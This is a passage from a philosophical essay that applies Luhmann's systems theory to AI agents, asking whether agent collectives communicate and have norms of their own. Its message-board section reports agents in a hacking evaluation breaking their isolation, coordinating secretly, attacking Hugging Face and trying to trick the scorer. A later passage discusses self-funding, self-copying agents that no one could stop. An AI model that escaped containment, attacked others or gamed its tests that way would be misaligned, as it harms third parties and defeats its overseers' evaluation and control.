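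Luhmann held that people are not parts of a social system, so it seems programs could take their place without changing what kind of system it is. The order for eight sacks still builds on an offer, which built on a request. But Luhmann also held that communication happens only with the help of minds. If the two programs don't think, their exchange might contain no communications, and without communications there would be no social system.

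### Two readings of Luhmann

The sociologist Elena Esposito, who co-wrote *Unlocking Luhmann*, examines this difficulty in *Artificial Communication?* (2017). She describes communication as both totally dependent on minds and totally independent of them. Layers of rock can inform a geologist, but they enter communication only when the geologist lectures or writes about them and somebody pays attention. But readers of the geologist's article don't know the geologist's thoughts, and they may learn something from it that its writer never had in mind.

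On a literal reading of this dependence, every communication needs minds attending to it. Grothe-Hammer holds a strict version, which requires at least two human beings. On the literal reading, the two agents communicated about flour only if they are conscious, and the order became part of communication only if a person later noticed it.

On the other reading, communication requires only a partner that is unpredictable enough and responds to what one does, whether or not it thinks. This follows if communication is made possible by double contingency, an idea Luhmann took from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. In double contingency, each party could act otherwise, each decides what to do in light of what the other does, and both know this. In a 1997 passage that Esposito cites, Luhmann called it an open question whether double contingency exists on both sides when someone works or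 plays with a computer, and whether to change the concept of communication to include such cases.

His comparison with the brain gives the second reading some support. A brain needs blood for oxygen and other things, and anything else that supplied them would do as well. If communication needs minds only because they respond in ways that nobody can infer from the message, something else might do the same. A defender of the first reading could answer that minds also supply understanding. But understanding in Luhmann's sense doesn't depend on what a particular hearer thinks. Esposito explains that it refers to the meaning a message offers to any possible participant.

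### People who communicate with machines

Esposito argues that successful algorithms reproduce the ability to communicate, and that comparing them with human intelligence is misleading. This is also the thesis of her book *Artificial Communication*. A watch gives us information, but we don't communicate with it or get angry with it for being late. If an ordinary machine becomes unpredictable, we think it is broken. But chatbot designers want answers that surprise the user and still fit the question.

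Luhmann claimed, partly as a joke, to communicate with his card index. He had spent decades linking its notes to one another, so a query could turn up combinations he had never stored. Robotic toys do less, according to Esposito, because they mostly reflect a child's own expectations. A search engine that ranks pages by how other people have linked to them shows its user those people's choices. She calls this "virtual double contingency" because the unpredictability is real but comes from other people, not the machine. She leaves open whether such exchanges count as communication or require a new concept.

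Gunther Teubner, who thought that a system's autonomy comes in degrees, approaches the question through law. *Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner, 2007) begins with a church court in Autun that tried rats in 1522 for eating barley. Luhmann accepted only human beings and social systems as actors, but Teubner sees no compelling reason for that limit. In his view, something becomes an actor when the surrounding social system attributes actions to it.

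He explains this practice as a way of coping with uncertainty. The miller may not know how the bakery's agent works, but if he treats it as a partner, he doesn't have to work out what causes its behaviour. He can make an offer, see how the agent reacts and adjust. This involves three fictions: that the agent is a black box, that double contingency exists between them, and that he can address the agent. In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), Teubner says that people already attribute a social identity and the ability to act to software agents. Teubner's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018) proposes giving them a limited legal status fitted to each role, rather than full personhood. A court could then treat an order as the agent's own act without deciding whether the agent thinks.

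This is a good argument about how courts and markets can deal with software. It is weaker evidence that agents could form a social system among themselves, because in Teubner's account an existing social system turns the agent into an actor. That system grants the agent's identity and could withdraw it, as with the bakery's entry in the register.

### What changes when no person takes part

In nearly all of these examples, a person takes the machine's output as an answer. Luhmann's card index, for example, is only paper without him to interpret it. When two programs exchange messages, no person projects a meaning onto them, so the second reading works only if each program adjusts to what it expects of the other.

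Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, builds on Luhmann and Esposito in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) and rejects the idea that programs could communicate without people. Fenoglio argues that communication between a person and a language model is real but one-sided in three respects. Only the person judges whether an output is correct, only people are responsible for the consequences, and an output doesn't count as a move in a conversation until a person takes it up, even if only to reject it. If the bakery's agent ordered eighty sacks, the owner would have to notice the mistake and pay for it.

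On this view, exchanges between programs are meaningful as long as people interpret them and answer for them at some stage. If people disappeared entirely, only "a signal-processing pipeline" would remain. Its messages could still have effects, but they would not be communication. Stable conventions among the programs would not count as norms either, unless people treated them as norms. Fenoglio holds that making the programs more capable would not change this, because taking full part in a conversation means having a position among others who can challenge and sanction you. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

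The argument is persuasive about responsibility, but it answers a different question from Luhmann's. Fenoglio says that the paper departs from Luhmann by denying that circulation alone gives a message standing, and accepts that a strict follower of Luhmann would object. Fenoglio takes the account of what a commitment requires from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone could accept all of that account and still think that the agents' messages connect in the way Luhmann's theory requires. No behaviour could refute Fenoglio's position, because it concerns the standing of programs, not what they do. Behaviour can still help us judge whether the second reading of Luhmann fits.

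### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI ran a large test of its models' hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. METR found that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they mainly hoped to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer.

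A month before METR's report appeared, Fenoglio called the incident "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because people had set the objective and were accountable for the breach. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether the agents were communicating in Luhmann's sense.

The first message on the board was a request for ideas about a task that seemed to have no solution. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Over the whole period, METR counted about 25,000 messages addressed to particular agents. Agents answered questions, asked for clarification and apologized for false alarms. They also developed words for claiming a job, telling others to wait and vetoing a plan.

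In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it did not respond. A second agent had a copy, but the team had agreed that only one agent should write to that location. The second agent looked up how a colleague had handled an earlier case, then announced a countdown to give others time to object. Nobody did, so it restored the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second for taking over. The agents used earlier decisions as premises for new ones and treated silence as consent, much as the bakery might. The procedure worked less well when another agent gave its colleagues about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when it heard nothing.

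This looks more like double contingency than anything in Esposito's examples, because each agent's choice depended on what it expected others to do. One could object that about 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single research model. Esposito says that people who reread their own old thoughts are not communicating with themselves, and perhaps the copies weren't communicating either. METR did notice agents understanding messages that seemed too brief to make sense, and suggests that being copies may have helped. But the agents had separate memories and, in many cases, different tasks. They also disagreed and could refuse each other's requests, which a person's old notes can't do. One agent promised to risk its own task in an experiment that might help the others, then tried to put it off, and a second agent pressed it to keep its word. Another refused to join the attack because it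 considered the attack malicious.

Maturana's objection applies to the board as well as the bakery, because the agents, not earlier messages, wrote each new message. Anyone who accepts Luhmann's account of the bakery despite this objection has little reason to reject the same account of the board because of it.

#### Who belonged to the board

It is less clear that the agents' system had a boundary than that they exchanged messages. Agents opened their messages with a shared marker, which distinguished these messages from the millions of other entries stored in the same place. They referred to "the board" and "the collective", and sometimes asked it for permission. As Teubner explains, Luhmann thought that a chain of communications becomes a collective actor when it describes itself and people attribute actions to that description. The board met both conditions at least in rudimentary form.

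But nobody decided who could join. Any agent that found the board could post there under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. The agents then adopted signatures to prove who had sent a message, but METR found only 429 signed messages by the end of that day, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. Some agents also exchanged messages and files elsewhere. The board was therefore at best a loosely bounded system, whereas the bakery's decisions about hiring and authority determine much more firmly which communications belong to it.

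#### What outlasted the agents

Some communication continued after individual agents had stopped. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to many others. Messages also stayed on the board when a technical reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Traffic fell sharply, but the signing scheme began the following day. Later, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted signing from the messages they found there.

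OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July when it replaced the system that held the messages. Two days later, an agent started the main board from scratch. The main board was therefore a new chain of communications, even though similar models had built both. Two bakers with the same training might open very similar bakeries, but the second would not be a continuation of the first.

METR had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. It did not investigate the later agents, because they fell outside the agreed dates. Because METR relied on AI readers, probably no person has ever read most of the messages. This is a difficulty for Fenoglio, on whose account the messages still do not count as communication, even though other agents answered them and acted on them.

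#### Continuing without a norm

If a social system requires conscious participants, the board was one only if the agents were conscious, and METR's evidence doesn't address whether they were. If double contingency is enough, the board was probably a social system for a few days, with a weak boundary. This second reading fits Luhmann's definition of understanding better, although it goes further than he did.

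If AI agents can form a social system, their communications can lead to further communications while the agents come and go. The board may even have had norms in Luhmann's sense, which are expectations that hold even when they are disappointed. One agent noted that many others were ignoring an instruction to wait, and decided to follow it anyway. But none of this makes the board's survival a standard of success, just as the bakery's run of decisions didn't make closing bad for the bakery. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had set, and each agent's run ended once it submitted an answer. If they had found a reliable way to trick the scorer, they could all have submitted their answers and left the board empty.

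## Whether an AI collective that pays its own way would have norms of its own

OpenAI supplied the computing for the agents on the message board, so they did not have to earn anything. The bakery does have to earn money, and the best case for saying that it has norms of its own starts with that fact. It will close unless its sales cover its costs, and it can change what it does when they don't. A business run by AI agents could be in the same position. Whether or not having to earn its survival is enough to give the bakery norms, the same answer should apply to the agents' business.

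This parity argument shows only that either both businesses have norms or neither does. It fails if another difference between them matters. For example, an agent can start another agent, but a bakery can't make bakers. Bakers also have lives that can go well or badly, which may not be true of agents.

### A translation business without employees

Suppose six AI agents sell translations online. One deals with customers, three translate, one checks the results, and one keeps the accounts and buys computing time. The operator, who set up the business, gave it 6,000 euros and will add no more. The business takes in 5,000 euros a month and pays out 5,500, nearly all of it for computing. These figures are a tenth of the bakery's, so the money will also run out after twelve months. The computing provider will then stop running the agents.

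The activities of this business depend on one another much as the bakery's do. Customers' payments buy computing time, the agents use it to translate, and good translations bring customers back. The business can also respond to danger. Suppose the agent that keeps the accounts introduces a rule that routine jobs go to a cheaper model whenever the reserve is below 4,000 euros. The rule takes effect in the fifth month and saves 600 euros a month, which turns the shortfall of 500 into a surplus of 100. If the cheaper translations drive away a tenth of the orders, receipts fall by 500 and the reserve still shrinks by 400 a month. The rule would still apply if newer models had replaced all six agents in the meantime.

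Suppose a publisher starts three agents to translate one manual. The publisher pays for their computing in advance, and the agents are meant to stop once they have delivered the translation. This team can do its job well or badly, but nothing it does keeps it going. If the budget runs out halfway through, the publisher has a problem, but the team has not failed to support itself, because it never had to. The bakery on the building site also had a planned end, but until then it had to sell enough bread to stay open. If the publisher paid month by month and could take its work elsewhere, the team would begin to resemble a firm with a single customer.

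| Question | Bakery company | Task team | Self-paying collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes its members? | Their parents; the bakery only hires and trains them | The publisher starts them, using a model that an AI company trained | Other agents can start them, using a model that an AI company trained |
| Who pays? | Customers | The publisher, in advance | Customers |
| Who can end it? | The owner, or creditors it can't pay | The publisher | The operator or the computing provider |
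| Who adjusts what it does? | The owner and employees, partly under standing rules | The agents, within the publisher's instructions | The agents, partly under rules that agents introduced |
| Who regulates it from outside? | Courts and authorities, which treat the company as a legal person | Authorities, through the publisher and the AI company | Authorities, through the operator and the AI company |
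| Do its members have stakes of their own? | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The law doesn't treat a group of agents as having duties of its own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) examines how the European Union's AI Act applies to agents. The Act places duties on those who supply and use AI systems. An operator could register a company to own the translation business, but the legal person would then be the company, not the six agents.

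### AI businesses that lost other people's money

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models by having them run businesses, tried something similar in late 2026. It gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with 1,000 dollars of capital per business, and let the models decide what to sell. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card and web hosting, and could start sub-agents.

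All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, with losses ranging from 18 to 503 dollars and 12 sales altogether. One of them, Translated by Tomorrow, sold translations, made one sale and lost 104 dollars. Across all 15, Faisal reports revenue of about 826 dollars and losses of 2,742.

Andon Labs had put up the capital, so it bore these losses. The losses don't include the cost of running the models, which would be the translation collective's largest bill. Even the worst-performing business still had about half its capital after 77 hours. The experiment therefore tested whether the models could make a profit in that time, not how a business behaves when it is about to run out of money.

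GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of 89 dollars, because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent more to get them and lost an average of 203 dollars per business. Selling nothing was the best strategy by Andon Labs' standard, but it would be a poor one for a business that had to keep paying for its own computing.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has run for much longer. An agent called Mona manages it, and human baristas serve the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona started in mid-April with a budget of 21,000 dollars. By 12 May it had spent more than 16,000, some of it on setting up the café, and taken in 5,700. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than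 ten purchases, and that on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in, which left nothing for coffee beans or wages.

Someone else has to cover such a gap. Andon Labs has committed to paying $7,500 a month in rent for three years on a San Francisco shop run by another of its agents, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. It has also built in protections for the people who work in its shops (Fortune, 2026). This treats them decently, but it gives the shops a soft budget constraint, like that of the bakery whose losses the town council covers.

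None of this shows that AI agents can't run a business that pays its way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports that GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with about $15,500 on average. An earlier shop in Anthropic's office became profitable after a second agent, acting as chief executive, gave the shopkeeping agent sales targets. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* suggests that the shop may have become profitable only because customers had grown tired of pressing the shopkeeping agent for discounts.

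Even if the agents made a profit, the standard they were meeting might be their designers' rather than their own. Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café and to be friendly. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent with 20 vending machines is instructed to maximize its net assets over 180 days. These are designer-derived norms. If the operator of the translation business told its agents to translate as many pages as possible and ignore payment, they might do so until the money ran out.

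The operator sets the agents' goal but doesn't decide what the business needs to continue. Whatever their instructions, the agents stop when nobody pays for their computing. Likewise, the bakery's owner can insist on selling loaves below cost but can't make the bakery survive it. The disputed step in the argument about firms is whether an unmet need is bad for the business itself, and replacing people with agents doesn't resolve it.

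### Why a language model fails the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions for agency to large language models such as ChatGPT and concluded that these models are not agents.

A model fails the individuality condition because it isn't the product of its own activity. Engineers train it and keep it running, and answering a question doesn't change it. It is even hard to say whether the system is the text the model is processing, the mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

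ChatGPT fails the normativity condition because nothing it does puts it at risk. During training, a loss function chosen by engineers measures its errors. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that ChatGPT could often find a mistake in its own answer when asked to look, but would not do so unprompted.

It is less clear whether models meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model responds only when prompted, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it partly shapes its own later output. Engineers increase this effect when they turn models into agents by adding external memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and exchanges with other agents. Barandiaran and Almendros think these additions make a system more of an active source of what it does, but don't give it an identity or norms of its own.

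Agent systems have changed a great deal since then, and some of these points are now weaker. The agents on the message board worked for days, started exchanges that nobody had requested, and sometimes reported their own mistakes unprompted, so it would be odd to call them merely reactive. But the objection about individuality still applies. The model behind the translation agents would be the same whether their business thrived or failed, and thousands of other customers may be using it.

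This argument is strong for models but weaker for a business that uses them. A bakery's oven also fails all three conditions, but that doesn't show that the bakery fails them. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves allow that something other than a metabolism can maintain itself and generate norms. Their example is a person's network of habits, which lasts because the person keeps acting on it.

The conditions therefore have to be applied to the translation business as a whole. Its accounts and rules determine which agents work for it and which debts it has to pay. It also seeks out customers and sets prices rather than just waiting for prompts. Its claim to individuality is about as good as the bakery's. So is its claim to norms, unless one accepts either of two arguments that would rule out norms for any software. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that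 an algorithm's goals always come from outside. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) argues that computation exists only relative to an observer and can't give anything intrinsic norms.

### An agent that stops when its balance is too low

An operator could try to give an agent something to lose by making its operation depend on its bank balance. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built such an agent on a test version of Solana, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, all computed from a secret key. At every step, the blockchain checks that the agent still has those weights, so nobody can secretly swap in a different network.

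Each step also costs the agent 10,000 units of the blockchain's currency. Over 168 steps, its balance fell from 12 million units to 10.32 million. The blockchain rejects any further step once the balance falls to 10 million, so the agent could have taken 32 more. When Suzuki drained another agent's account below this floor, the blockchain rejected its next step.

The agent earns nothing. Its operator funded the account, and the currency is worthless on the test network. Suzuki treats a positive balance only as a precondition for the agent's survival, and denies that it gives the agent intrinsic norms. Such norms would require the agent to "produce the organisation whose viability sets the norm", and a stopping rule that someone else built in doesn't meet that requirement.

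This seems right, partly because the agent's payments don't buy the electricity or processor time it uses. Its operator's computer provides both. If someone removed the stopping rule, the agent could run as before with an empty account. The floor could therefore just as well have been higher or lower, like the setting on a thermostat. The translation business, by contrast, pays for things that translating uses up. If its provider stopped charging, somebody else would have to pay for the electricity.

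Having real bills to pay is not enough to meet Suzuki's requirement, though. If the operator wrote every rule and assigned every role, the translation agents would be maintaining an organization that somebody else had produced. They would come closer to meeting the requirement if they had worked out themselves who checks whose translations, what to charge and when to save money, and kept revising these arrangements. The same standard applies to a bakery, and one whose owner decides everything might not meet it.

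### Agents that start other agents

The bakery failed the six-question test for autopoiesis mainly because it does not produce its own people. The translation business does better because, when orders pile up, the agent that deals with customers can start two more translators, write their instructions and give them the glossary. Some programs can even pay for copies of themselves. Suzuki describes one by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami that funds its copies by selling digital collectibles on the Ethereum blockchain, so buyers' choices determine which versions spread.

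The translation business starts its own agents, but an AI company trained the model they use, and the provider's machines run it. In this respect the agents resemble a virus, which carries the instructions for making more viruses but needs a cell to build them. Yeast builds its own parts from sugar and other nutrients. The business would be more like yeast if it trained its own models, though it would still need chips from a factory. So the business has a better claim than the bakery to produce its own members, but a much weaker one than a cell.

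The translation business is also less precarious than the bakery because software is easy to copy. A bakery that runs out of money loses its staff to other jobs, and after a few months there is little left to reopen. If the translation business runs out of money, its operator can save the agents' instructions, customer records and glossary and restart it a year later, so the business would be interrupted but not destroyed. Jonas would therefore class it with machines rather than organisms.

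A collective that can pause may still have norms. Dried yeast can sit in a packet for months and start growing again in warm water, and poison is still bad for it. But being able to pause weakens the claim that the collective must earn money to exist. If someone will keep its files even when it earns nothing, it needs money only to be active, and only losing the files would end it. The parity argument works best for a collective whose records disappear when it stops paying for storage.

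### Members with nothing to lose

If the bakery's norms are really those of the people involved in it, some of those norms come from Marta and her colleagues, who need their wages and may be proud of their bread. The translation agents don't need wages, and if Barandiaran and Almendros are right about the models behind them, nothing can go well or badly for the agents. In that case, the collective can't get norms from its members.

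The collective can still get norms from other people's interests. Its operator may hope for a profit, and a hospital that orders patient leaflets in eight languages has good reason to want accurate translations. But the hospital has no particular interest in this business surviving. If another service is just as good, the hospital loses very little when the collective closes. The bakery's closure harmed no one only because of several coincidences, and far fewer would be needed for a collective of agents to close without harming anyone.

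One objection to firms having norms also doesn't apply to the agents, because they have nothing to protect. When the bakery's staff cut costs, a critic can say they are only protecting their jobs. With the agents, the critic would have to say instead that they are following the operator's instructions, which is harder to maintain if the agents introduced the cost-cutting rule themselves and the operator has never heard of it.

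Stapleton and Froese might deny that the business is a collective agent, because its members may not be agents in their sense. But a bacterium can have norms even though its molecules are not agents.

### The owner's vote and the operator's switch

The operator can switch off a profitable collective, just as the bakery's owner can dissolve a profitable company. The owner has to follow a procedure, settle the company's debts and give the staff notice, while the operator may need only a single command. This difference is mostly a matter of law and convenience. If a legislature required operators to give customers three months' notice, switching off a collective would be more like dissolving a company.

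In one respect, the switch is less of a problem for the collective than the vote is for the bakery, because the owner closes the bakery under the company's own rules. An operator who cuts off the agents' computing power acts from outside the collective, like someone who kills an animal.

The operator's power to rewrite the agents is a more serious difference. The bakery's owner can train Marta, argue with her or dismiss her, but can't edit her memory. The operator can change every agent's instructions overnight, delete the rule about the reserve and remove every record of it. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to generate its own norms, and it is doubtful that the collective does so if all its standards remain in force only because the operator leaves them alone. But how often the operator uses this power also matters. A collective that had run for ten years without interference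 would have a better claim to having norms of its own than one whose operator adjusted it every morning.

The blockchain agent shows that someone can have the power to stop a system without the power to change its rules. The power to change the programs that govern the agent's steps was permanently given up on 2 August 2026. The operator can still stop the agent by shutting down the computer that does its calculations, or take it over by copying its key.

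Suzuki regards these remaining powers as important for safety. If an agent earned its own money, kept its key out of its operator's reach and made copies of itself, there might be no single person who could stop it. Suzuki wants a group to have a way to vote to pause such agents, and wants it in place before anyone builds one. The parity argument gives no reason to object, because even if stopping were bad for a collective, it would not follow that anyone had a moral duty to keep it running.

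### The verdict on the collective under each view of firms

If the bakery has norms of its own because it maintains itself and adjusts when something threatens it, the translation business can have them too. On this view, the bakery doesn't have to be alive to have norms, so being made of software doesn't rule out the collective. Running out of money would then be bad for the collective even if its operator had lost interest and its customers had found other translators, at least if its records would disappear as well. The publisher's team would have no such norm, and neither would Andon Labs' 15 businesses, which did not have to pay for their own computing from their earnings.

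If the bakery has only borrowed norms, so does the collective described here, and it has fewer people to borrow them from. It succeeds or fails by the standards of its operator and customers. But this might not be true of every collective. One that trained its own models, maintained its own machines and could not be rewritten by an operator would depend on people much less than the bakery does, though it would still need customers. Someone who denied that it had norms of its own would need a reason other than dependence on people, such as that it isn't alive.

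If organizations can have norms of their own to varying degrees, the collective may have a stronger claim than the bakery in some respects, because it can start its own members and they have no private plans that compete with its rules. Its claim may be weaker in others, because it may be easier to pause and its operator can rewrite it. A bakery with long-standing rules for protecting its reserve would have a better claim than six agents following an operator's instructions, but a collective that had developed its own rules and paid its own bills for years might have a better claim than a bakery whose owner decides everything.
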